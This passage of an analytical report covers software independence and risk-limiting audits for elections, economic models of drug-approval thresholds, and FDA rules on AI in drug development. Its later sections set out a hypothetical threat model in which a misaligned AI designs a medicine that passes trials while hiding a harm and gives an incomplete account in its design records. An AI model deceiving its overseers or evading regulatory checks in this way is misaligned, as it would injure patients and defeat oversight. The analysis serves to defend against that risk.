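NIST had no example of a rigged voting machine, so it argued from what an attacker could do and from fraud in other kinds of computing. Critics could fairly call the danger speculative, but a regulator that waited for proof might never get it, because tampering could go undetected on a machine without an independent record.

### Software independence, phrase by phrase

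Rivest, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Wack, of NIST, proposed a different requirement. They call a voting system *software-independent* if "an undetected change or error in its software" cannot produce "an undetectable change or error in an election outcome".

"Change or error" covers both sabotage and ordinary bugs, so an auditor doesn't have to work out which occurred. The definition includes only "undetected" faults because officials can handle known faults in other ways. Rivest tells readers to presume the fault was there from the start and that both the developer and the certification laboratory missed it.

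"Software" has a broad meaning here. According to NIST, it stands for any complex technology, including programs built into chips.

An "undetectable" change is one that leaves no sign that anything has gone wrong. Rivest and Wack accept that software will have faults and that someone may tamper with it. They require only that if either changes the result, someone other than the attacker, such as a voter, an official or an outside observer, is sufficiently likely to find out. The software itself does not count as evidence, because Rivest considers it too hard to evaluate.

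The last phrase, "election outcome", limits what the definition covers. A program that displayed one candidate's name slightly brighter might sway some voters, but Rivest excludes this because there is no correct outcome until voters have made their choices.

Rivest also offers a thought experiment for applying the definition. A system is *software-dependent* if someone who had secretly replaced all of its software with their own could change the winner without fear of detection.

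Rivest and Wack call a system *strongly* software-independent if officials can both detect an error in the outcome and correct it without holding the election again, and *weakly* software-independent if they can only detect it. A machine that prints a paper record of each vote may be either, depending on whether the law lets officials use the paper as the official ballot.

### From the machine to the paper

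In the most common software-independent system, voters mark a paper ballot by hand, a scanner counts it, and officials keep the paper. Rivest sums up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system." The scanner's software may be buggy or malicious, but it cannot change the marks on the paper, so officials can check its totals by counting the ballots by hand.

Paper protects voters less well when a machine fills in the ballot, because a malicious machine could print the wrong name. Rivest assumed that enough voters would check their printouts to notice. Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *A Declaration of Software Independence*, cite considerable evidence that voters rarely check and are unlikely to spot altered votes. A blind voter may need software to read the printout aloud. Hand-marked ballots are therefore better evidence, although some voters cannot mark them.

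### Gaps in the original definition

Jamroga and colleagues translated the definition of software independence into mathematics and found that it left several things open. A system that rejected every result, right or wrong, would meet the literal definition, because it includes no penalty for false alarms. The definition also does not specify who must be able to detect an error, or whether that person must be able to prove it to anyone else. A check is of little use if it is too expensive or illegal, so the researchers define software independence relative to a particular set of available audits.

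A deliberately weak audit illustrates another gap. Officials publish scanned images of all the ballots, and auditors recount the images and compare one randomly chosen paper ballot with its image. If malicious software has altered 5% of the images, the auditors have only a 5% chance of detecting it. The system still meets the original definition because detection is possible.

The stricter version that Jamroga and colleagues propose treats the election as a game between an attacker and a checker. The checker chooses an audit plan without knowing the attack. The attacker knows the plan and can adapt to it, but does not know which ballots the auditors will draw. Two numbers measure how well the checker does against the worst possible attack: ε, the largest chance of rejecting a correct outcome, and δ, the largest chance of accepting a wrong one. Ignoring the evidence and tossing a coin gives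 ε + δ = 1, so a useful audit must bring the sum below 1. A full hand count of trustworthy ballots reduces both to zero.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

Counting every ballot by hand is slow. A *risk-limiting audit* examines a random sample and continues to a full count only if the sample leaves too much doubt. Officials first choose a *risk limit*, the largest chance they will accept that the audit lets a wrong outcome stand. In the type of audit called *ballot comparison*, they then take these steps:

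1. They announce the result and fix the scanner's record of how it read each ballot. They check that these records add up to the announced totals.
2. They draw ballots at random, for example by rolling dice in public to produce the starting number for a published selection program.
3. They find the chosen paper ballots, read them by eye and compare each one with the scanner's record.
4. They calculate whether the sample is strong enough evidence for the announced winner. If it is, the audit stops.
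5. If it is not, they draw more ballots. If doubt remains, they count all the paper by hand, and that count replaces the announced result.

The sample can be small. Suppose the scanner reports that a candidate won by 10% of all ballots cast. If that outcome is wrong, the scanner overstated the winner's lead by at least that much. One misread ballot can add at most two votes to the lead, by turning a vote for the loser into a vote for the winner, so the scanner must have misread at least 5% of the ballots. A randomly drawn ballot then has at most a 95% chance of matching its record, and the chance that 59 all match is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.9%. If 59 ballots match, the officials have met a 5% risk limit.

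In practice a scanner and a person may disagree about a faint mark, and officials do not want to count a million ballots because of one smudge. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, use a method that allows for some discrepancies. If the auditors find none, the number of ballots they need is

*n* = 2γ × ln(1/α) / *m*

where α is the risk limit, *m* is the margin as a share of all ballots, and γ is a number slightly above 1, commonly 1.03905, that makes room for errors. For a 10% margin and a 5% risk limit, this gives 2 × 1.03905 × 2.996 / 0.10 = 62.3, which rounds up to 63 ballots. If the auditors find one ballot on which the scanner overstated the lead by one vote, they need 76. If they find one on which it turned a loser's vote into a winner's, they need 131.

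The size of the electorate does not appear in the formula, so 63 ballots are enough for a large city or a whole country. The margin affects the sample size much more. The table also includes *ballot polling*, a simpler audit for scanners that keep no record of individual ballots. The ballot-polling figures are averages for the BRAVO method of Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012), assuming the announced vote shares are accurate.

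| Winner's margin | Ballot comparison, no discrepancies | Ballot polling, average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63 | About 600 |
| 5% | 125 | About 2,400 |
| 1% | 623 | About 60,000 |

Halving the margin doubles the work in the first type of audit and quadruples it in the second. In a very close election, a full count may be easier.

### Why the guarantee survives hostile software

The calculation does not depend on why the scanner misread the ballots. An attacker can write any program, but in this example a program that changes the winner must make at least 5% of the electronic records differ from the paper ballots.

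Knowing the audit procedure does not help an attacker. A designer who faces fixed tests can try one product after another until something passes. An election attacker could rehearse the audit a thousand times, but officials draw a new sample after the announcement, and whatever program the attacker chose has at most a 5% chance of getting past it. Officials must finalize the scanner's records before the draw, because otherwise malicious software could correct the records of the chosen ballots and leave the others false.

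Under a 5% risk limit, an attacker who altered the outcomes of twenty elections might still get away with one. The other nineteen would probably end in a full count and an investigation, so the attack would poorly suit someone who wants to stay hidden.

Jamroga and colleagues show that, with secure hand-marked ballots, an audit with risk limit α never overturns a correct outcome and lets a wrong one stand with a probability of at most α. This depends on several things outside the voting software:

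- The paper must be complete and genuine. A thief who replaces a box of ballots can defeat a perfect audit.
- Officials must have decided correctly who was eligible to vote.
- The draw must be random, and the people reading the ballots must be honest.
- The audit's own software must work. This is the easiest condition to check, because anyone can write a second program and run it on the same public data.

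In *Software Independence Revisited*, Rivest and Virza therefore endorse a framework by Stark and Wagner that adds a *compliance audit*, which checks that nobody has compromised the paper trail. Auditors might compare the seal on each ballot box with a photograph taken at the polling place, and the number of ballots with the number of voters who signed in. Jamroga and colleagues point out that a system in which one trusted official counts the paper in private would also be software-independent, although the official could lie. Software independence guards only against the voting machine, so other safeguards must protect the rest of the system.

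### How far federal standards have gone

NIST's 2006 draft recommended that the next federal standards require software independence. The Election Assistance Commission, the agency that certifies voting systems, adopted this requirement in February 2021 as part of version 2.0 of its Voluntary Voting System Guidelines. Under guideline 9.1, no error or fault in a system's software or hardware may cause "an undetectable change in election results". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Election Systems* (2024), the guidelines are voluntary under federal law, but many states require some or all of the certification programme, so manufacturers tend to follow them. Manufacturers can meet the software independence requirement with paper records or a cryptographic system that lets voters verify the count. In 2024 only paper-based systems were on the market.

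The old machines are going out of use slowly. According to the Election Assistance Commission's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* (2025), the agency stopped accepting new systems under earlier versions of the guidelines in November 2023, but systems certified under those versions keep their certification, and officials may still buy them if state law allows. The agency certified the first system under version 2.0 in July 2025. By October 2026, its *Certified Voting Systems* listed four systems certified under version 2.0, at least two of them versions of the same product.

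One newly certified system, made by the non-profit VotingWorks (2026), is the first open-source system to win federal certification. Anyone can read its code, but the company does not rely on that to meet the requirement. According to VotingWorks' *Software Independence*, the company relies on hand-marked ballots and on scanner records that auditors can compare with them.

The standards are now hard to change. Huseman (2026) reported in *Trump fires all commissioners of federal election agency* that President Trump fired all the agency's commissioners in July 2026. According to Stella (2026) in *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency*, the staff can still certify systems but cannot adjust the requirements. Verified Voting, an advocacy group, had urged the agency to let technical staff revise the detailed requirements without a vote of the commissioners.

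The larger gap is that certification makes an audit possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does one. The Congressional Research Service describes a bill that would have required states to audit federal elections. Under Rivest's definition, a paper-based system remains software-independent even if nobody looks at the paper, though he thinks skipping the audit should never be an option.

### What could serve as a medicine's paper ballot

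A similar check on a medicine would need a record of its effects that neither the sponsor nor the designer could alter unnoticed. The closest equivalents are records such as death registers, hospital files and insurance claims, which show what happens to patients and are kept by people with no stake in the product. They could reveal harm from a medicine that passed an assay because the assay measured the wrong property.

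CDC relied on reports from dialysis units in roughly this way when it traced the heparin reactions to Baxter's product. Reports that pass through the manufacturer, as Ranbaxy's did, are less independent.

Health records are poorer evidence than ballots in several ways. A ballot shows what the voter chose, but a death certificate does not show whether the patient would have lived without the drug. To find that out, investigators need similar patients who did not take it, which a randomised trial provides for its participants. An election audit also only has to detect large attacks, since changing the winner of a race with a 10% margin means misreading at least one ballot in twenty. A drug can do serious harm to far fewer than one patient in twenty, so a small sample could easily miss it. Somebody also has to compare the health records, and researchers in St. Louis did this for heart surgery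 only years after the heparin contamination.

Elections and drug review differ most in what can be done after an error is detected. Officials can correct a wrong count from the paper ballots, and if they finish the audit before the winner takes office, the error need not have any lasting effect. Patients have to take a medicine before anyone can record what it did to them. Independent health records could therefore provide, at best, the equivalent of what Rivest and Wack call weak software independence, which allows an error to be detected but not corrected. A regulator can withdraw the product to protect later patients, but it often cannot reverse the injuries that revealed the problem. Comparing the records regularly would at least reduce the number of people injured before anyone noticed.

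## Approval rules for sponsors who know more than the regulator

Besides checking a sponsor's evidence, a regulator can make bad applications unprofitable. Trials are expensive, so a company that knows its drug is useless has reason to pay for one only if its chance of winning approval by luck is high enough. Economists call this a *principal-agent problem*, in which a principal (here the regulator) sets rules for an agent (here the sponsor) who knows something the principal does not.

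### When a useless drug is worth testing

In the basic model, a trial costs C, approval brings the sponsor a profit of R before subtracting that cost, and a useless drug passes with probability α, the false-positive rate. The regulator announces its rule, and the sponsor then decides whether to pay for a trial. A sponsor with a useless drug expects to gain αR − C, so it pays for the trial when αR is greater than C.

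Suppose α is 5% and R is $1 billion. The chance of approval is then worth $50 million to the sponsor of a useless drug. If the trial costs $30 million, the sponsor expects to make $20 million and applies. If it costs $60 million, the sponsor expects to lose $10 million and stays out.

The same statistical test can therefore work well in one market and badly in another. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, give an example of a $10 million trial that leads to approval for 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval brings in $100 million, sponsors of useless drugs stay out, and every approved drug works. If it brings in $1 billion, all the sponsors of useless drugs apply. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be useless.

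Tetenov introduced this model in 2016. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2021) summarizes his result that a rule gives the best worst-case outcome exactly when no useless product can expect to recover the cost of its trial. In the basic game, this means setting α no higher than C/R. The worst outcome under such a rule is that nobody applies, whereas if useless products could make money and nearly all candidates were useless, approvals would do more harm than good.

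### Licences that depend on the evidence

A regulator often doesn't know R, because the sponsor has done the market research. Bates and colleagues propose a way around this:

1. The regulator offers a menu of licences. Each sets out in advance how much profit the sponsor may earn for every possible trial result.
2. The sponsor chooses a licence, pays C and runs the trial.
3. The sponsor may then earn up to the amount its licence allows for that result.

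The menu includes only licences under which a useless drug would earn, on average, no more than the cost of its trial, C. Dividing the maximum earnings a licence allows by C gives an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the drug is useless. After a $60 million trial, an e-value of 10 would let the sponsor earn up to $600 million, while an e-value of 0.5 would let it earn at most $30 million, half the trial's cost.

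A sponsor with an effective drug does best by choosing an all-or-nothing licence, which amounts to an ordinary statistical test with a false-positive rate of C/R, the cost of the trial divided by the value of the market. For a $60 million trial, that rate is 6% if the market is worth $1 billion and 0.6% if it is worth $10 billion. The regulator doesn't have to calculate the rate, because a sponsor that expects a larger market has its own reasons to choose the stricter test.

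The rule can also be very lenient, allowing a false-positive rate of 20% if the trial costs a fifth of the possible profit. That would be safe only if sponsors knew which of their drugs were useless, and Bates and colleagues acknowledge that sponsors seldom do. In *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023), the same researchers recommend roughly C/4R for the FDA, or 1.5% in the $60 million example. They aim to keep useless drugs to about a quarter of approvals, and they accept that share because rejecting an effective drug usually does society more harm than approving a useless one.

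Bates and colleagues also calculated whether a company could profit from testing a placebo under simplified versions of the FDA's rules. They assumed Phase 3 costs $50 million in total.

| Approval rule | Chance that a placebo passes | Expected gain if approval is worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
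| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| One success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's normal practice, but the agency did approve the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

Prasad and Makary's figures allow a similar check of FDA's new one-trial default. If an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of succeeding by luck and a trial costs $30 million to $150 million, testing the drug is profitable on average when approval is worth more than $1.2 billion to $6 billion. If the sponsor had to pay for two trials and succeed in both, approval would have to be worth more than $96 billion to $480 billion. FDA will also ask for confirmatory evidence, which should make the one-trial route less attractive than this calculation suggests.

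### Finding the best threshold

Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, let the sponsor choose the size of its trial as well. The regulator approves a drug if its *p-value* is below a published threshold. The p-value is the chance that a drug no better than existing treatment would do at least as well in the trial as the sponsor's drug did. The sponsor pays a fixed cost plus a cost for each participant.

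A sponsor that knows its drug is worse than existing treatment runs the smallest trial allowed, because extra participants only make the drug more likely to fail. If the sponsor knows the drug is better, it adds participants until the next one would cost more than the improved chance of approval is worth.

The best threshold depends on a *critical threshold*, at which the sponsor of a drug exactly as good as existing treatment would break even. In this model, such a drug passes with a probability equal to the threshold, whatever the trial's size. The critical threshold is therefore the cost of the smallest trial divided by R, which is again C/R.

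Below the critical threshold, no sponsor with an inferior drug applies, so a stricter rule prevents no more bad approvals but drives away sponsors of effective drugs with small markets. Above the threshold, the regulator approves more inferior drugs and misses fewer good ones. The best choice is therefore at or above the critical threshold, and close to it if the regulator considers approving an inferior drug much worse than missing a good one.

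Hossain and colleagues applied the model to public estimates of costs and revenues. Median fixed costs were $648 million for cancer drugs, $141 million for cardiovascular drugs and $886 million for vaccines. Ignoring the cost per participant, the critical threshold is 5% when revenue is about $13 billion for a cancer drug, $2.8 billion for a cardiovascular drug and $18 billion for a vaccine. They conclude that the usual 5% threshold is about right for a drug with median revenue in each class. For a cancer drug that earns $5 billion, the critical threshold is between 10% and 20%, so they argue that the current rule may discourage less profitable drugs.

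This agreement with practice is weaker than it looks. FDA's long-standing two-trial rule lets through far fewer than 5% of placebos. The fixed costs also include research and development, much of which a company has already paid for by the time it learns that its drug is useless. Only the remaining costs can deter it from continuing. If those are a $50 million trial and revenue is $13 billion, the critical threshold falls from 5% to about 0.4%.

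### Sponsors who are unsure or cautious

Real sponsors have beliefs about whether their drugs work, but they can't be certain. In *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024) show that a sponsor's decision to pay for a trial reveals something about those beliefs, because a sponsor that wants profit must think its drug has some chance of working.

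A rule that deters sponsors who know their drugs are useless may still let many useless drugs through. In the example with a $60 million trial, $1 billion in profit and a 5% false-positive rate, a sponsor that knows its drug is useless stays out. But suppose a sponsor thinks there is a 98.9% chance that its drug is useless, and that an effective drug would be certain to pass. Its chance of approval is about 6%, just enough to break even. If every applicant were like this, about 82% of approved drugs would be useless. Lowering the false-positive rate to 1.5%, as the C/4R rule recommends, reduces this worst-case share to 24%.

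Companies that dislike risk need more confidence in a drug before they apply, so fewer doubtful drugs enter trials. Shi and colleagues estimated the effect for a drug worth $25 billion if it works and $800 million if it doesn't, and a trial that costs $200 million. When companies care only about average profit, at most 7.2% of approvals are useless under a two-trial rule and 38.8% under a stricter one-trial rule. When companies are highly cautious, the limits are 3.5% and 22.9%. A regulator would need to be sure that companies were this cautious before relying on the lower limits.

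*Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) proposes a menu of tests at different costs, so that the sponsor's choice of test reveals more about its private beliefs. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the framework of Bates and colleagues to adaptive experiments, in which earlier results can influence later steps.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, apply the same approach to companies that sell AI models. A company pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on how its model performs in tests. The researchers prove that two conditions are necessary for such a scheme to keep out every company that breaks the rules without driving away those that comply. Any random mixture of forbidden models must also be forbidden, and the set of forbidden results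 must include its own boundary.

Many reasonable rules fail this condition. Suppose a model must be at least 70% accurate for each of two groups of people. One model scores 90% for the first group and 60% for the second, and another has the opposite scores. Both break the rule, but a company that picks between them at random for each user averages 75% for each group and passes, without improving either model. The regulator can prevent this by forbidding the mixtures too, but it would then exclude some companies that comply.

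### A designer who wants to do harm

All of these models assume the sponsor wants money. Hossain and colleagues describe the behaviour they study as "not inherently malicious", and Singh and colleagues state that their scheme does not physically exclude anyone. The scheme relies on rule-breaking companies choosing to stay out because they expect to lose money.

Now suppose a hostile designer decides whether a product goes to trial, and a company pays for it. The designer values the harm that would follow approval at H. The table repeats the first example, with a false-positive rate of 5%.

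| Who decides | Value of approval | Trial cost to the decision-maker | Expected gain | Goes ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking sponsor | $1 billion | $30 million | +$20 million | Yes |
| Profit-seeking sponsor | $1 billion | $60 million | −$10 million | No |
| Hostile designer | H | Nothing | 0.05 × H | Yes |

Raising the cost of the trial to $600 million would not change the last row. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the designer's expected gain to 0.001 × H, which is still positive. Even if the designer had to pay for the trial, the regulator could not calculate a cost high enough to deter it without knowing how much money the designer would give up to cause harm.

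Cost can still limit the number of attempts. A sponsor with $600 million can pay for ten $60 million trials. If each product can pass only by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 40% at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 5% at a rate of 0.5%. A stricter test therefore makes a false approval less likely even when it doesn't deter anyone from trying.

A trial's false-positive rate applies only to drugs that lack the benefit the trial measures. A hostile product that has this benefit would pass as often as any other effective drug, which is 80% of the time in Bates and colleagues' example. Their model also excludes hidden actions by the sponsor that affect the trial's outcome, such as designing a product around the test.

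### What holds whatever the sponsor wants

Some of the results in these papers are purely statistical, while others also need a sponsor that responds to money.

| Result | Needs a profit-seeking sponsor? |
|---|---|
| A drug without the tested benefit passes a properly run trial with probability at most α | No |
| The e-value of such a drug averages at most 1 | No |
| Sponsors of useless drugs stay out when αR is less than C | Yes |
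| No inferior drug wins approval below the critical threshold | Yes |
| Paying for a trial shows some confidence in the drug | Yes |
| Useless drugs make up no more than a known share of approvals | Yes |

Sponsors' motives can make a large difference to the share of approved drugs that are useless. Suppose there are 1,000 useless drugs and 100 effective ones, a trial costs $60 million, approval brings $1 billion in profit, and the test passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If every sponsor knows whether its drug works and wants profit, only the effective drugs enter trials, and the regulator approves 80 of them. If sponsors ignore money and enter every drug, the regulator also approves about 50 useless drugs, or 38% of all approvals, even though the test's false-positive rate is still 5%.

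A licence that caps profit does not limit harm if the sponsor is willing to sell the drug at cost to millions of people. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, the regulator instead uses the trial result to decide how widely the sponsor may market the treatment. This would restrict the number of people exposed whatever the sponsor wanted, although strong evidence of benefit would still raise the limit for a product with a hidden harm.

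### The company still has something to lose

A defender of these models could reply that a human company, not an AI system, pays for the trials and loses money if its product injures people. Bates and colleagues leave lawsuits, liability and reputational damage out of their calculations, all of which would make a bad application less attractive. Fines and prosecutions add to the risk, though they did not stop Ranbaxy.

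Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that its AI-designed drug is harmful in a way the trial would miss. If the harm came to light, a $1 billion profit would become a $10 billion loss. With an 80% chance of approval and a $60 million trial, the company still expects to make about $650 million, so liability of this size would not deter it from applying. But finding out beforehand whether the drug was harmful would be worth about $80 million to the company, which gives it a reason to pay for extra checks.

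That incentive weakens if the harm is hard to trace. If there were only a 50% chance of anyone linking the injuries to the drug, the same information would be worth about $37 million. A small company might also go bankrupt long before paying $10 billion, so it has less reason to worry about the full loss.

In these models, the regulator learns from a sponsor's willingness to pay because the sponsor knows more about the product. But if an AI system has designed a hidden harm into the drug, the sponsor may know no more about that harm than the regulator does. Its willingness to pay for a trial then shows only that it believes in the drug.

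## Medicines designed by AI: an honest company with an untrusted designer

The danger that a misaligned AI system might design a harmful medicine for an honest company is hypothetical. No AI system is known to have designed a medicine to hurt people, and AI has only recently become good enough at designing medicines for the question to be worth asking.

### What AI can design so far

Many modern medicines are proteins that work by *binding* (attaching) to a particular molecule in the body. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes how the company's general-purpose models design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Protein design usually requires specialised biology models.

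The protein company Onava helped test the designs in the laboratory. The figures below come from *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Nanobodies are small antibody-like proteins.

| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies | 182 | 128 | 70% |
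| Redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66% |

In the first task, GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' three-dimensional shapes. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences, which a laboratory needs to make a protein, and chose the candidates for testing. Each of the five targets had at least one design that bound to it, but nine designs in ten failed. The model did much better when it reworked existing antibodies, presumably because they already provided most of a working design.

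RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper, although the two figures come from separate experiments. On a benchmark for building proteins around a given structural feature, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the standard, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. These benchmark scores are calculations, and laboratory tests have yet to confirm them.

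An AI-designed vaccine has already been tested in people. Watanabe's *AI Designed a Vaccine to Fight Every Coronavirus* describes the first human trial of pEVAC-PS, which the *Journal of Infection* published in June. DIOSynVax, a company spun out of Cambridge, used software to compare the surfaces of related coronaviruses and design a protein with the features they share. A vaccine based on this protein might protect against the whole family, including viruses that have not yet infected anyone.

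The trial enrolled 39 healthy volunteers, who received two doses four weeks apart. None had a serious adverse event. The paper called the immune response "modest and variable". Researchers measured binding antibodies to three viral proteins in four dose groups and found a significant rise in only one of the twelve comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one would look significant by luck 46% of the time. But the one significant rise came at the highest dose and against the vaccine's own protein, where a real response would be most likely to appear. Tests of whether the antibodies could block a virus gave two significant results out of eight, and no group improved against the virus that caused SARS.

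Watanabe offers two explanations unrelated to the design: the vaccine delivers its protein as DNA, a method that has often produced weak responses in people, and all the volunteers had already had COVID vaccines. The developers are working on an mRNA version. Recruitment began in December 2021, so the trial is also poor evidence of what the AI models of 2026 can do.

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. One earlier AI candidate did not get past Phase 1, and another failed in Phase 2.

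These results make the scenario unlikely for now. A hostile designer would have to produce a medicine that works as promised, passes the tests and also does harm, which is harder than producing one that works. A system whose designs mostly fail to bind cannot reliably produce even a working medicine. This protection will weaken as design improves, because the ability a hostile designer needs is the same one that would spare companies their failed trials. Both require predicting very well what a medicine does in the body.

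### A plan that nobody at the company knows about

The earlier cases all had a human wrongdoer who could have talked.

| Case | Evidence given to regulators | Who knew of the deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ranbaxy | Partly false | Senior managers and other employees |
| Heparin | Potency results could be true | Whoever added the cheaper substance |
| Volkswagen | True emissions results, undisclosed software | People inside the company |
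| Hostile AI designer | True | Nobody |

If an AI designed the medicine, investigators could interview every employee under oath and hear only honest answers. Neither rewards nor the threat of prosecution would help.

The company's honesty is also an advantage. Ranbaxy forged records and withheld its auditor's reports, whereas an honest company would want to find a hidden fault before it harmed patients. It could give FDA the model's working notes, the code it ran and the candidates it rejected. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model first proposed how two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support the interaction. Chemists can follow and question such a record.

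Such a record would still be the designer's own account. It could accurately explain why the medicine works and leave out whatever else the medicine does. Rivest refused to count voting software as evidence about itself, and the same caution makes sense here. The record can help in choosing tests but cannot replace them.

If an AI-designed medicine turned out to be harmful, it might not be clear at first whether the cause was misalignment, an honest mistake by the model, or a person who had tampered with the model or given it hostile instructions. In all three cases, the company would have submitted true data about a bad product. FDA could withdraw the product without knowing the cause, but it would need to know the cause to decide what to do about the model's other designs. Investigators would look for the same mistake in similar products if the mistake was honest, but if the harm was deliberate,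 they would have to suspect everything the model had worked on. They could identify those products only if companies had recorded which model designed each medicine.

### What regulators ask about AI

FDA's drug centre dealt with more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. The agency's main advice to sponsors is in FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance. It covers AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and recommends seven steps:

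1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's *context of use*, meaning its exact role and whether other evidence will also bear on the question.
3. Assess the model's risk.
4. Plan how to show that its output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for its role.

The risk in step 3 depends on *model influence*, which is how much the answer rests on the model compared with other evidence, and *decision consequence*, which is how serious a wrong answer would be. FDA gives two invented examples. In one, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and a model alone decides which trial participants are at low enough risk to go home after their dose. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, a model inspects images of vials to check that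 each contains the right volume. A wrong volume could cause medication errors, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch by other means, which lowers the model's influence and makes the overall risk medium.

For a high-risk model, FDA may ask how the model works, what data its developers trained it on and how accurate it is, with confidence intervals. The test data should be independent of the training data. If people will use the model's output to make decisions, the sponsor should test how well the people and the model perform together. If the model falls short, the sponsor can add other evidence, test the model more rigorously, introduce further controls, change its approach or drop the model.

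This is sensible protection against honest error. The difficulties FDA lists are unrepresentative training data, conclusions that are hard to explain, uncertain accuracy, and performance that changes when new data differ from the old. None involves a model that works against its user. FDA defines model risk as the possibility that an output leads to a wrong decision and an adverse outcome, "not risk intrinsic to the model". The guidance does not cover cybersecurity, although FDA tells sponsors to consider it.

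The guidance also excludes drug discovery, the stage at which an AI system would design the molecule. FDA doesn't explain the exclusion, but the likely reason is that every drug faces the same tests later. This reasoning works well for honest mistakes, but not for a drug designed to evade those tests.

As a result, a sponsor could follow every step of the guidance without telling FDA anything about the model that designed its drug. If the sponsor used a second model instead of an animal study to predict the drug's toxicity, the guidance would cover that model and probably rate its risk as high. That model might be the more important one to examine, since a wrong safety prediction removes a check. But if both models came from the same developer, or a single model did both jobs, FDA would learn how reliable the toxicity predictions were but nothing about the model's role in designing the drug.

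European regulators have taken a similar line. In January 2026, FDA and the European Medicines Agency released ten shared principles for using AI to generate evidence about medicines (FDA, 2026). McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* notes that these are not formal guidance. The principles cover AI that generates or analyses evidence in non-clinical studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and monitoring after approval, but again not discovery.

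FDA has not finalized its own 2025 draft guidance on AI, which Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development* described as "still pending finalization". FDA's drug centre has added AI to its planned guidance topics for this year, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*.

Staff departures may slow this work. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the agency had lost its commissioner, chief AI officer and acting chief information officer. The acting commissioner said AI was still a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, listed as a contact in the 2025 draft, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now led the agency's AI efforts. In November, FDA (2026) said a regulatory framework for AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence", was a key priority.

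The simplest improvement would be for FDA to ask sponsors to name the model and version that designed a medicine, and to keep the design records. This would cost companies little. If investigators found a hidden harm, they could trace the model's other products, but these measures would not reveal the harm itself.

### Matching the evidence to the uncertainty

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised tools that could help researchers design drugs ten times faster. In *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, published by the Petrie-Flom Center in August 2026, the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi reply that faster design does little to shorten the process of proving that a medicine works in patients. As design speeds up, they expect companies to ask for shorter or smaller trials, and sometimes to skip traditional effectiveness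 trials entirely.

Epstein and Niazi don't want FDA to refuse every such request. They propose that each major requirement specify the uncertainty it is meant to resolve. FDA would then accept a validated model, a laboratory analysis or a small targeted study if it can resolve that uncertainty, and insist on a randomised trial if nothing else can.

They give *biosimilars*, near copies of existing protein medicines, as an example of where a trial may be unnecessary. Laboratories can compare a copy with the original in such detail that a further trial in patients sometimes adds little. The opposite extreme is a new kind of Alzheimer's drug aimed at a mechanism that nobody has shown to matter in people. Even a confident prediction from a model would not be evidence that patients improve.

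The proposal includes safeguards. FDA should test models against real patients' outcomes, not only against other models. Reviewers should be able to see a model's training data and assumptions, and the ways it can fail. Monitoring should continue after approval.

Epstein and Niazi do not discuss hostile designers, but their rule could help against one. FDA would drop a test when a model could predict its result. A designer with a similar model could also predict that result and design the product to pass. The remaining tests would have results that are hard to predict, so a designer would find them harder to prepare for. This helps only as long as the designer cannot predict much more than the regulator's model can.

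The rule's weakness is that somebody must first list the uncertainties. An honest sponsor would list the ones it knew about, such as the right dose or the risk to the liver, but not a harm it had never thought of. FDA might then waive a study that would have revealed that harm by accident. The biosimilar comparison is safer in this respect. It tests for any difference from a product that patients have used for years, so nobody has to know in advance what the difference might be.

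### How far to trust today's models

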